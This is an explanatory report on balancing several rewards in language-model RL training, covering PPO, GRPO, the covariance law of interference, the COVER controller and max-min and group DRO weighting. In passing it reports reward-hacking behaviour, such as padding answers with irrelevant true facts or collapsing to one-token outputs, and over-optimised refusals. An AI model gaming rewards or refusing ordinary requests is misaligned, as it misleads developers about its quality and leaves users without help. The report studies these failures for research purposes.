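# Balancing several rewards in language model training with max-min and distributionally robust optimisation

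## Training one model on several rewards

Developers usually want a language model to make true statements, give useful answers and avoid helping anyone cause harm. Much of this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model generates responses, a scoring system grades them, and an algorithm makes the better-graded ones more likely. The standard algorithms accept one grade per response, so a developer with three grades has to combine them, usually by adding them up with weights chosen before training starts. Max-min methods, a smaller family, adjust the weights during training to put more weight on whatever the model currently does worst. They take their mathematics from distributionally robust optimisation, the study of how to optimise for a worst case.

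Researchers use the terms *objective* and *reward* loosely. In this report, an objective is one quality the model should have, such as factuality, helpfulness or harmlessness, and a reward is the number that a response gets for one objective.

### From human comparisons to a score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response $y$ gives $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model answers $x$ with $y$. Reinforcement learning researchers call this distribution over responses the *policy*. Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes.

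Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known way to train a policy towards human judgements. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes it in three steps. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. Next, they show people pairs of responses to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a second network, the reward model, on those choices. Finally, they adjust the policy so that its responses score higher with the reward model.

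The link between choices and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one, then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If one leads by 2, it is expected to be preferred about 88% of the time. Training fits the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The predictions depend only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. A reward model learned this way therefore has no natural zero, which is harmless with one reward but makes several rewards hard to compare.

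Since a reward model is a rough stand-in for human judgement, a policy that trains against it for long enough tends to drift into responses that score well and read badly. Developers hold it back with a *KL penalty*. They keep a frozen copy of the model from the first step as a reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

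The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses sampled from the current policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to responses and grows as those probabilities differ more. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much extra reward is needed to offset a given increase in KL.

### From a score to an update

The basic method is to sample some responses and change the probability of each in proportion to its *advantage*, which is its reward minus a baseline. Subtracting the baseline means that a response becomes more likely only if it scored better than expected. If every response scores between 8 and 9, using raw rewards would raise the probability of all of them, including the one that scored 8, which should become less likely. In *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, Shen, Luo and colleagues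 (2026) derive both of the algorithms below from this starting point. The algorithms differ mainly in where the baseline comes from.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets it from a critic, an extra network of about the same size as the policy, which predicts from a half-written response how much reward is still to come. Each token's advantage $A$ reflects how far the outcome beat that prediction. PPO then limits the size of the step. Let $\rho$ be a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. PPO maximises the average of

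$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a token with positive advantage has become 20% more probable than when it was sampled, raising its probability further doesn't increase PPO's objective until the next batch. In RLHF, PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward at each token.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the critic. It samples $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. If their rewards are $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

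$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ gets this advantage. The clipping is the same as in PPO, but the KL penalty becomes a separate term in the loss. DeepSeek sampled 64 responses per question.

Suppose a prompt has eight sampled answers, with reward 1 for a correct one and 0 for a wrong one. If four are correct, the formula gives them an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of GRPO towards prompts whose answers vary little in correctness. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation removes the bias, but then a rare success on a hard question counts for less. The formula also discards the level of the rewards. Four answers scoring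 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2 get the same advantages as four scoring 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. A method that depends on which objective is doing badly must therefore use the rewards from before the normalisation.

### Why developers keep the rewards apart

A developer could train a model on a single reward by asking people which response is better overall. But the objectives conflict on some prompts, and a single overall score does not show which ones.

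Refusals are the standard example of conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. A model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb is harmless but unhelpful. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, uses this example to explain why the strong reward models it covers tend to rank low on harmlessness if they rank high on helpfulness. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports the same conflict during training. Some policies over-optimised harmlessness and were of little use. Part of the problem was that the data showed what not to do with a harmful request, but not what a good reply would look like. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

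Factuality conflicts with helpfulness less obviously. An answer that states one safe fact has perfect precision, while a complete answer with fifty facts probably contains an error. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and tested it on six sets of questions that call for long answers. With a reward for factual precision alone, the share of claims that a web search supported rose from 45.0% to 69.7%, but a GPT-4o judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's only 43.5% of the time. Adding a reward for the number of correct facts raised precision to 74.5% but lowered the win rate to 36.9%. The model had learned to pad its answers with true but irrelevant statements. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney and then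 listed facts about immigration law.

Adding a reward for relevance helped. Training on precision and relevance together gave 68.1% precision and a 54.4% win rate. All the graders were automated, so we don't know how human readers would rank these answers. Still, the pattern makes sense, because each reward on its own leaves a gap that the policy can exploit, and another reward closes it.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) tested whether one reward model could learn several objectives together. It trained 54 reward models, some on helpfulness comparisons, some on harmlessness comparisons and some on both. The mixed models often did worse than the specialists, which were trained on one objective. On one set of pairs, built so that the worse answer looks helpful, the harmlessness specialists picked the right answer 74% of the time,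 the helpfulness specialists 23% and the mixed models 21%. Nearly half of the neurons tied to one objective also served the other. Copying those neurons' activations from a specialist into a mixed model shifted its scores, and the two kinds of specialist shifted them in opposite directions. The networks were GPT-2 and SmolLM2, which are tiny by current standards, and a larger reward model may have room for both objectives. Even so, max-min methods need a separate score for each objective, because they can't identify the worst one from a single combined score.

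Some of the conflict depends on how developers define the objectives. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's training for GPT-5, in which a reply counts as helpful if it either does what the user asked or offers a clear explanation and a safe alternative. A good refusal therefore counts as helpful, and the two rewards conflict less often.

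### Putting the rewards back together

Sooner or later the separate rewards have to become one number, the *composite reward*. Usually it is a weighted sum,

$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k} w_k = 1,$$

where $r_k$ is the reward for objective $k$. The set of all weight vectors that meet the two conditions is the *simplex*. Under *fixed weighting* the developer picks a point in it before training and stays there; under *dynamic weighting* the point moves as measurements come in. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, describe combining rewards in one of these two ways as common practice. The factuality experiment used fixed weighting, with 1 on precision and 0.1 on relevance in its main run, or about 0.91 and 0.09 after rescaling to sum to one.

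When rewards are added, a high score on one objective can offset a low score on another. OpenAI's GPT-5 recipe avoids this by multiplying a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A bare refusal with safety 1 and helpfulness 0.1 gets 0.55 from an equal-weight average but 0.1 from the product. A detailed answer that plainly breaks the rules, with safety 0 and helpfulness 1, gets 0.5 from the average and 0 from the product. The product never exceeds the lower of the two scores, which makes it similar to a max-min rule. However, it applies to single responses, while max-min methods use averages over many.

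### Highest average or highest minimum

A change to a model is easy to judge when it is a *Pareto improvement*, meaning that it raises the expected reward on at least one objective and lowers it on none. Papers in this field often report their gains in these terms. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), for instance, reports as its main result that dynamic weights reached solutions that Pareto-dominated those from fixed weights. In the factuality experiment, the model trained on precision and relevance was a Pareto improvement on the original Llama, with higher precision, more correct facts and a win rate above 50%. It was not a Pareto improvement on the model trained on precision alone, because its win rate was 10.9 points higher but its precision was 1.6 points lower. Choosing between those two models requires a judgement about how much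 each objective matters.

Work on training with several rewards has two common aims. Let $J_k(\pi)$ be the average reward that policy $\pi$ earns on objective $k$. One aim is to maximise the weighted average of these rewards, $\max_\pi \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi)$. The other, the *max-min objective*, is to maximise the lowest of them, $\max_\pi \min_k J_k(\pi)$. The table shows three imaginary models that the two aims rank differently when the average uses equal weights. *Disparity* is the spread between a model's rewards on its different objectives, measured here as the highest minus the lowest.

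| Model | Factuality | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Average | Minimum | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | **0.70** | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | **0.55** | 0.10 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.00** |

Model A has the best average and model B has the best minimum. Model C has no disparity but is worse than B on every reward, so low disparity alone doesn't make a model better. A method can reduce disparity just by making the model worse at what it did well.

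In statistics, the max-min rule goes back to Abraham Wald, who in the 1940s proposed choosing the procedure with the smallest worst-case expected loss. In ethics, it is the egalitarian rule that a society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible, which Chakraborty and colleagues take from the economist Amartya Sen.

Maximising the minimum reward makes sense because users do not experience an average. Someone who gets dangerous instructions from model A gains nothing from its excellent factuality. However, this rule ignores changes in every reward above the lowest. A fall in A's helpfulness from 0.90 to 0.60 would count as an improvement if harmlessness rose from 0.30 to 0.31. If harmlessness stops improving, for example because its reward model is noisy, most of the training can go into trying to raise it without success.

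A developer who dislikes model A can also get B with a fixed weighted average. B scores higher than A if harmlessness gets just over half the weight and the other two objectives split the rest equally. But to choose those weights, the developer has to know before training that harmlessness will lag, and by how much. With dynamic weights, they don't need to know this in advance.

Unlike averaging, max-min requires someone to decide which scores on different objectives count as equally good, because otherwise "the worst objective" has no clear meaning. For example, adding 0.4 to every harmlessness score in the table does not change the preferences that a Bradley–Terry reward model predicts. All three averages rise by the same amount, so A still has the highest. But the minimum is now 0.70 for A and 0.60 for B, so the max-min choice changes from B to A, although no model has changed its behaviour.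 Averages have a related weakness, since doubling the scale of one reward doubles its effective weight, but shifting a reward's zero point does not affect which model has the highest average.

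## Why fixed weights favour the easiest reward

When a model trains on a weighted sum of rewards, the sum usually rises, but some individual rewards may not. Lu and Jiang call it *interference* when training improves some objectives while another gets worse. To find out how common this is, they trained language models on two or three rewards at a time, using nine algorithms for setting the weights, one fixed and eight dynamic. They also derived a formula that predicts which rewards a small training step will raise.

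### The covariance law

Take a single prompt $x$, and suppose that training moves the policy from $\pi$ to the distribution that best balances a higher composite reward against the size of the move:

$$\pi^{+} = \arg\max_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)\Big\}.$$

The KL term here compares the new policy with the policy one step earlier, not with the frozen reference model. The step size $\eta$ controls how far the policy may move. The solution is

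$$\pi^{+}(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,y)}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. For small $\eta$, $e^{\eta R}$ is close to $1+\eta R$ and $Z$ is close to $1+\eta\bar R$, where $\bar R$ is the average composite reward of the policy's responses to $x$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\pi^{+}(y\mid x) \approx \pi(y\mid x)\,\big[1+\eta\,(R(x,y)-\bar R)\big].$$

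With $\eta = 0.1$, a response that scores 0.2 above the average becomes about 2% more likely. To see what this does to objective $k$, multiply both sides by $r_k$ and add up over all responses. The change in the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{+}}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k] \;\approx\; \eta\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r_k(x,y)\,\big(R(x,y)-\bar R\big) \;=\; \eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k, R).$$

Under the covariance law, an objective improves if, among responses to the same prompt, those with a higher composite reward also tend to do better on that objective. The full version averages the covariance between the composite reward and the objective over prompts, with an error of order $\eta^2$. Evolutionary biologists use the same relation for natural selection, where a trait's average changes in proportion to its covariance with fitness.

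Real training only approximates this step, because it changes the parameters of a network and because PPO and GRPO ignore tokens whose probabilities have already moved past the clipping limit. Lu and Jiang prove a version for clipped updates that guarantees improvement as long as clipping removes only a small part of the update.

For a weighted sum, the covariance splits into parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,R) = w_k\,\mathrm{Var}(r_k) + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_j).$$

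The first part is a reward's contribution to its own growth, which is never negative. The rest comes from the other rewards, which raise it if they tend to favour the same responses and lower it if they tend to favour different ones.

The formula shows why an easy reward rises faster. Training can only choose among responses that the model already produces, so a reward has an effect only if those responses differ on it. Suppose two rewards are each 1 for success and 0 for failure. If half of the responses to a prompt succeed on the first, its variance is 0.25. If one in fifty succeeds on the second, its variance is about 0.02. Even with equal weights, training on the first reward raises that reward about thirteen times as fast as training on the second raises the second.

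In *ParetoSlider*, Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026) warn of a related problem in image and video models, where rewards often differ in scale and variance and the "loud" ones can take over the gradient. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, also say that fixed weights steer training towards the easiest or densest reward. *Focal Reward* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on lists of grading criteria. Under fixed weights, the criteria with the most room for improvement gained only a little.

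### Two rewards that disagree

Suppose that, among a model's responses to typical prompts, helpfulness has variance 0.04, harmlessness has variance 0.01, and the covariance between them is −0.015. The standard deviations are 0.2 and 0.1, and the correlation is −0.75. Let $w$ be the weight on harmlessness, so that helpfulness gets $1-w$. Per unit of step size, the changes are

$$\text{helpfulness: } 0.04(1-w) - 0.015w = 0.04 - 0.055w,$$

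$$\text{harmlessness: } 0.01w - 0.015(1-w) = 0.025w - 0.015.$$

Helpfulness rises if $w$ is below about 0.73, and harmlessness rises if $w$ is above 0.6.

| Weight on harmlessness | Change in helpfulness | Change in harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.0125 | −0.0025 |
| 0.65 | +0.0043 | +0.0013 |
| 0.70 | +0.0015 | +0.0025 |
| 0.80 | −0.0040 | +0.0050 |

With equal weights, harmlessness falls even though it makes up half of the composite reward. A developer who watches only the composite won't notice the drop, because the composite rises by 0.005. Under this law the composite can never fall, because its change is proportional to its variance.

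The covariance between these two objectives is plausibly negative. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) describe helpfulness, harmlessness and humour as trading off against one another in *Which Preferences to Train On?*. Tanwar and Atanasova found a possible cause inside the reward models, where neurons that support one of the two objectives often suppress the other.

Even when two rewards disagree, some range of weights raises both unless their correlation is exactly −1. This range narrows as the correlation becomes more negative. At −0.9, with the same variances as before, it runs only from 0.64 to 0.69.

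The range also moves during training, because the variances and the covariance depend on the current policy's responses. Suppose the model in the example becomes helpful on most prompts, so its responses vary less in helpfulness. The variance of helpfulness drops to 0.008 and the covariance shrinks to −0.006, while the variance of harmlessness stays at 0.01. Both rewards now rise if the harmlessness weight is between about 0.38 and 0.57. A weight of 0.7 improved both rewards at the start but now makes the model less helpful. Equal weights now improve both, although they made the model less harmless at the start. No weight lies in both ranges, so any fixed choice hurts one objective in at least one of the two stages.

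Lee and colleagues make a related argument for models that are given the desired weights in their prompt and trained on many different weightings. Sampling mostly balanced weightings was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but humour and helpfulness required more lopsided ones. Which weightings are hard depends on the objectives, and Lee and colleagues expect this to change as the policy improves.

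Small declines also add up. Lu and Jiang illustrate this with a policy that chooses between two responses. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.6 on harmlessness, and a cautious answer scores 0.4 and 0.9. With equal weights, the full answer has a composite reward of 0.75 and the cautious one 0.65. At a step size of 1, each step multiplies the odds of the full answer by $e^{0.1}$, or about 1.11. If the policy initially gives the full answer 10% of the time, it reaches 50% after 22 steps and 90% after 44, and average harmlessness drops from 0.87 to 0.63. The covariance between harmlessness and the composite reward is negative throughout, but it is largest in magnitude midway and shrinks towards zero as the full answer takes over, so it is a weak warning sign once most of the decline has happened.

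The same reasoning applies to the choice of training data. In *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026) prove that a pair of responses eases the conflict between objectives if and only if it meets a criterion called reward consistency, which they check with reward models. Training on pairs built to meet this criterion improved harmlessness and helpfulness by 23% on average over the original data. This method reduces the conflict that makes the weights hard to choose, without changing the weights themselves.

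### Nine algorithms on mathematics problems

Lu and Jiang's main experiments use MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and three small models from Alibaba: Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Simple rules produce the three rewards, each 0 or 1. *Accuracy* is 1 if the final answer is correct. *Clarity* is 1 if the response has a marked final answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list or words like "first" and "then". *Conciseness* is 1 if the response is shorter than the average response so far in that training run.

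The one fixed method, Linear, gives each reward a third of the weight. The other eight adjust something as training goes on:

- Dynamic is the method from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*.
- Lagrangian maximises accuracy while trying to hold clarity and conciseness at 0.9 or above.
- Smooth Tchebycheff raises the weight of each reward according to how far its average is below the best value seen so far.
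- GradNorm and FAMO try to keep the objectives improving at similar rates.
- MGDA looks for an update direction that suits every objective, and PAMA adapts this idea to language models.
- Nash-MTL treats the choice of weights as a bargaining problem between the objectives.

An objective counts as suffering interference if it falls from its peak by more than 15% of the range it covered during training, and by more than the usual noise between evaluations, while at least one other objective improves after that peak. The 30 runs that used GRPO on MATH-500 tested the nine algorithms and Lu and Jiang's own method on each of the three models, and 20 of them showed interference.

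They chose the 15% threshold after seeing some of the results, because it separated training on accuracy alone, which lost at most 11% of its range, from training on three rewards, which lost 23% to 45%. The count therefore depends somewhat on a threshold chosen to fit the data, but most of the declines are too large for this to matter. A second set of runs used REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient algorithm without clipping. In these runs, accuracy on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model started at 0.48. Under every method except PAMA, it rose to between 0.53 and 0.58 and then fell to between 0.38 and 0.46. Under PAMA it fell by only 0.04, which still counts as interference.

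The next table compares training on one reward with training on all three, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. These runs also used REINFORCE.

| Rewards in training | Accuracy | Clarity | Conciseness | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 1.000 | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 0.535 | 0.893 | 0.597 | 505 |
| Clarity only | 0.134 | 0.948 | 0.007 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 2 |
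| All three, Linear | 0.359 | 0.992 | 0.969 | 113 |
| All three, Dynamic | 0.361 | 0.994 | 0.949 | 112 |

Training on accuracy alone also produced clear answers, presumably because working in steps helps the model get the right result. Adding the other two rewards raised clarity by another 0.1 and cut answer length by more than three quarters, but lowered accuracy by 0.18. Accuracy in mathematics peaked at about 0.50 early in training, then fell as the answers got shorter.

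The fixed weighting succeeded by its own standard, the equal-weight average of the three rewards, which is 0.77 for Linear and 0.68 for the model trained on accuracy alone. But the lowest of the three rewards is 0.36 for Linear and 0.54 for the accuracy-only model. Part of the problem is therefore the goal itself, which the developer would not endorse on seeing the result. Changing how the weights respond during training won't help unless it also changes that goal.

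The conciseness reward probably makes the problem worse. It compares each response with the model's own past average, so once the responses get shorter, they have to get shorter still to earn the reward. A fixed limit of, say, 300 tokens would not reward further shortening once the model met it. The study doesn't test such a limit, but it might reduce interference.

Dynamic weighting did not solve the problem. With GRPO, all ten methods interfered on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base and nine of ten on the instruction-tuned version. Smooth Tchebycheff is the most relevant of these methods to max-min training because it favours whichever objective is lagging and updates its weights by mirror descent. On both Qwen2.5 models, it and Lagrangian kept accuracy higher than the other methods did, but accuracy still fell, and their responses were longer and less clear.

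Methods that look for conflicts between gradients, such as MGDA, are most useful when the gradients point in opposite directions. Lu and Jiang measured the angle between the gradients of each pair of objectives and found that the gradients mostly pointed in slightly similar or unrelated directions, so these methods may have found few conflicts.

### Other tasks and other models

On IFEval, a test of whether a model follows formatting instructions, the rewards were constraint following, conciseness and "helpfulness", which counted words up to a limit of 150. Helpfulness declined under Linear and ended at 0.715. Several dynamic methods did much worse. Smooth Tchebycheff ended up producing one-token responses, which scored 1.0 on conciseness, 0.24 on constraint following and zero on helpfulness. PAMA produced responses of the maximum length. MGDA and FAMO got nearly perfect helpfulness but reduced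 constraint following to 0.54 and 0.49. Of the nine algorithms, only Linear and Dynamic kept all three rewards above 0.69. Reacting to whichever reward is behind can therefore do more harm than leaving the weights alone, especially if one reward has a shortcut as easy as writing a single token.

On IFEval, changing the fixed weights had effects that would be hard to predict from the weights. Increasing the weight on helpfulness from 0.33 to 0.55 raised the helpfulness score to 0.993. Conciseness also rose, from 0.904 to 0.957, even though its weight was reduced, while constraint following fell from 0.693 to 0.612. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained models to produce diagrams of business processes, the original reward beat all three reweighted versions on every measure of quality, including the measures given extra weight.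 One possible explanation in the paper is that the model has little left to learn from when a single component dominates the reward and the sampled answers barely differ on that component.

Equal weights gave mixed results on the other datasets in Lu and Jiang's study. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, the pass rate fell from 0.565 to 0.424 when the second reward was conciseness. On XSum, a news summarisation dataset, coverage of the reference summary fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as the summaries shrank to about four tokens. Faithfulness here measures how much of the model's text overlaps with the reference, so a very short summary can score well while leaving out nearly everything. It rose from 0.155 to 0.794.

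The rewards did not interfere with each other on GSM8K, a set of primary school word problems, where accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.85. With the same base model, they interfered under every method on MATH-500. Perhaps easy problems don't need long answers, so brevity hurts accuracy less.

PKU-SafeRLHF, the only safety dataset in the study, also showed no interference, but this is very weak evidence about safety. The harmlessness reward came from a classifier that detects toxic language and doesn't check whether the model is helping with something dangerous. The model scored 0.999 both before and after training. A reward that barely varies has almost no covariance with anything, so training could not have raised it. The helpfulness reward again just counted words. The study therefore doesn't test the conflict between helpful answers and refusals that motivates much of this work.

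Interference depends heavily on the model. Under GRPO, it occurred with only one of ten methods on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, compared with nineteen of twenty on the two Qwen2.5 models. Model size doesn't explain the difference. In runs on MATH-500 or algebra problems with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, accuracy fell from an early peak of 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base. It also fell on two instruction-tuned models, from 0.50 to 0.38 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.74 to 0.51 on Ministral-8B. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on one set of problems and from 0.49 to 0.95 on the other. That model's answers also shrank, from about 1,900 tokens to 650, but they were still several times as long as the other models' final answers of about 100 tokens.

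Lu and Jiang offer a partial explanation, based on a condition under which training converges to the best composite reward. The condition is easier to meet if the model already gives a high probability to the response that earns this reward. A model that sometimes writes short, clear and correct solutions can learn to write more of them, while one that never does will improve on some objectives but not others. The explanation fits the results, but they couldn't test it directly because the condition also depends on properties of the network that are impractical to compute.

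### COVER, a controller based on covariance

If an objective falls when its covariance is negative, a natural response is to watch the covariance and raise the objective's weight when it gets too low. This is what Lu and Jiang's own method, COVER, does. After each update, it measures the covariance $c_k$ between reward $k$ and how strongly the update pushed each response up or down. It keeps a running average $\bar c_k$ and compares this with a target $c_k^*$:

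$$\delta_k = \max(0,\ c_k^* - \bar c_k), \qquad w_k \leftarrow w_k\,e^{\eta_w \delta_k}.$$

An objective's weight grows when its covariance is below its target and otherwise stays the same. The weights don't have to sum to one, so an objective loses influence only when the others gain weight. With the study's setting of $\eta_w = 0.05$, a shortfall of 0.1 raises a weight by 0.5% per step, or about 65% over 100 steps.

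COVER's clearest gain was on MBPP, where it raised the pass rate's share of the weight from 50% to 63%, and the pass rate fell by 0.090 instead of 0.141. Conciseness ended lower, at 0.720 instead of 0.864, so this was a different trade-off rather than a Pareto improvement.

The paper's first version, which called the method CTWA, reported that the method kept MATH-500 accuracy higher on the Qwen2.5 models than every rival except Lagrangian. In the current version's repeated runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, COVER finished at 0.353 and Linear at 0.359. COVER did no better because its default covariance target for accuracy was 0.15 and the measured covariance was normally between 0.05 and 0.16, so the controller rarely had much to correct. A target of 0.40 raised final accuracy to 0.435, but the covariance never reached that target, so the weight on accuracy rose at every step until it was 74% of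 the total weight. A developer could get a similar effect by gradually raising the weight on a schedule, without measuring covariances.

Larger models need different targets. On Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a target of 0.10 gave a final accuracy of 0.449, compared with 0.299 for Linear, whose runs varied a lot. With a target of 0.40, accuracy averaged only 0.160 after 210 steps. So COVER requires choosing targets instead of weights, which may be easier but still takes some trial and error.

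The IFEval results give some evidence that the timing of the weight changes matters. COVER scored 0.714 on constraint following, compared with 0.676 when the weights were fixed at its averages. But the fixed weights scored higher on helpfulness (0.764 against 0.729), and the differences are not much larger than the variation between runs.

COVER failed on XSum because it raised the weight on coverage too slowly. Coverage lost nearly half its value in the first ten steps, while its share of the weight rose only from 33% to 35%. Coverage collapsed again around step 100, when its share was 40%. The share reached 68% by the end, but coverage finished at 0.053, the same as under Linear. Once a model writes only four-token summaries, its samples include no good long ones for a higher weight to reinforce.

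A different weakness appeared on PKU-SafeRLHF, where harmlessness was already at 0.999, so its covariance was close to zero and always below target. COVER therefore raised the weight on harmlessness at every step, until about 70% of the total weight was on a reward that had almost no room to improve. A max-min rule would not have done this, because it sets weights by the level of each reward, and harmlessness was near the top of its scale.

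### When the covariance misses a decline

The law predicts that a reward with a positive covariance will rise. On MBPP, the pass rate's covariance under Linear was positive at almost every step and averaged 0.008, but the pass rate fell by 0.141. Coverage on XSum had a negative covariance in only 2% of steps, but it lost more than three quarters of its value. The prediction also failed in the other direction on PKU-SafeRLHF, where helpfulness rose from 0.39 to 0.72 although its covariance was very slightly negative on average.

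The gradient measurements on MATH-500 raise the same difficulty. If no two gradients conflict, a small enough step along their weighted sum should not make any objective worse, yet accuracy fell.

There are several possible reasons, and the study does not distinguish between them. The law describes infinitely small steps, but real steps are larger. It treats the responses to each prompt separately, while in a real network an update on one prompt also changes the responses to others. It also predicts the average reward on the training prompts, while the study reports accuracy on unseen test problems, which can fall even when the model gets slightly better on its training batches.

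The size of the covariance was more informative than its sign. On GSM8K, the covariance for accuracy averaged 0.057 during the first 35 steps, while accuracy rose from 0.08 to 0.90, and 0.009 afterwards. The covariance for faithfulness on XSum likewise fell from 0.008 during the main rise in faithfulness to 0.002 once it had levelled off. A small covariance therefore suggests that an objective has stopped improving, but it doesn't show whether the objective will hold steady or fall. Developers have to measure the reward itself to find that out.

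## Worst-case weighting and the mirror descent update

Max-min methods compare reward levels and move weight towards the lowest. Most adapt Group DRO, an algorithm that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) developed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* for classifiers that do well on average but badly on rare kinds of input.

One test of group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) was to train a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The birds were pasted onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appeared over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. This made four groups of images, by bird and background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. Ordinary training, which minimises the average loss (a measure of error), produced a network that classified 97.3% of test images correctly but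 only 60.0% of those in its worst group. Group DRO instead minimises the highest of the four groups' average losses. If we replace the groups with objectives and the losses with negated rewards, this becomes the max-min objective, which maximises the lowest average reward.

Group DRO helps only if the worst group still has the highest loss during training. In one experiment, networks learned to recognise blond hair in celebrity photos, where the rarest group was blond men. Ordinary training and Group DRO both fitted almost every training photo, and both got 41.1% of the worst group right on test photos. With a strong penalty on large parameters, which stopped the networks from memorising the photos, Group DRO got 86.7% of the worst group right and ordinary training got 37.8%.

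### An adversary that chooses the weights

Researchers usually describe distributionally robust optimisation as a game. The developer picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary then picks the weights that make it look worst. If the adversary may choose any weights in the simplex $\Delta$, the result is

$$\min_{w\in\Delta}\ \sum_k w_k J_k(\pi) \;=\; \min_k J_k(\pi).$$

A weighted average of rewards is never lower than the lowest reward, and it equals the lowest reward when that reward gets all the weight. Suppose a model earns 0.8 for factuality, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. Equal weights give 0.5, while the worst weights, (0, 0, 1), give 0.2. Maximising the lowest reward is therefore the same as maximising a weighted average whose weights are chosen by an adversary to make it as low as possible.

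The objective becomes milder if the weights have to stay close to some starting weights $p$. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) works out the case where the KL divergence between the two may not exceed a fixed budget. Its adversary reweights models of an environment, but the algebra is the same for objectives. The worst allowed weights are

$$w_k = \frac{p_k\,e^{-bJ_k}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{-bJ_j}},$$

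where $b$ is zero for a budget of zero and rises with the budget. With equal starting weights, the example gives:

| KL budget | $b$ | Factuality | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| 0.11 | 2 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 0.48 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| 1.10 or more | no limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.20 |

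With a small budget, the better-scoring objectives keep some weight, so a large loss of helpfulness for a tiny gain in harmlessness no longer counts as an improvement, as it can under strict max-min.

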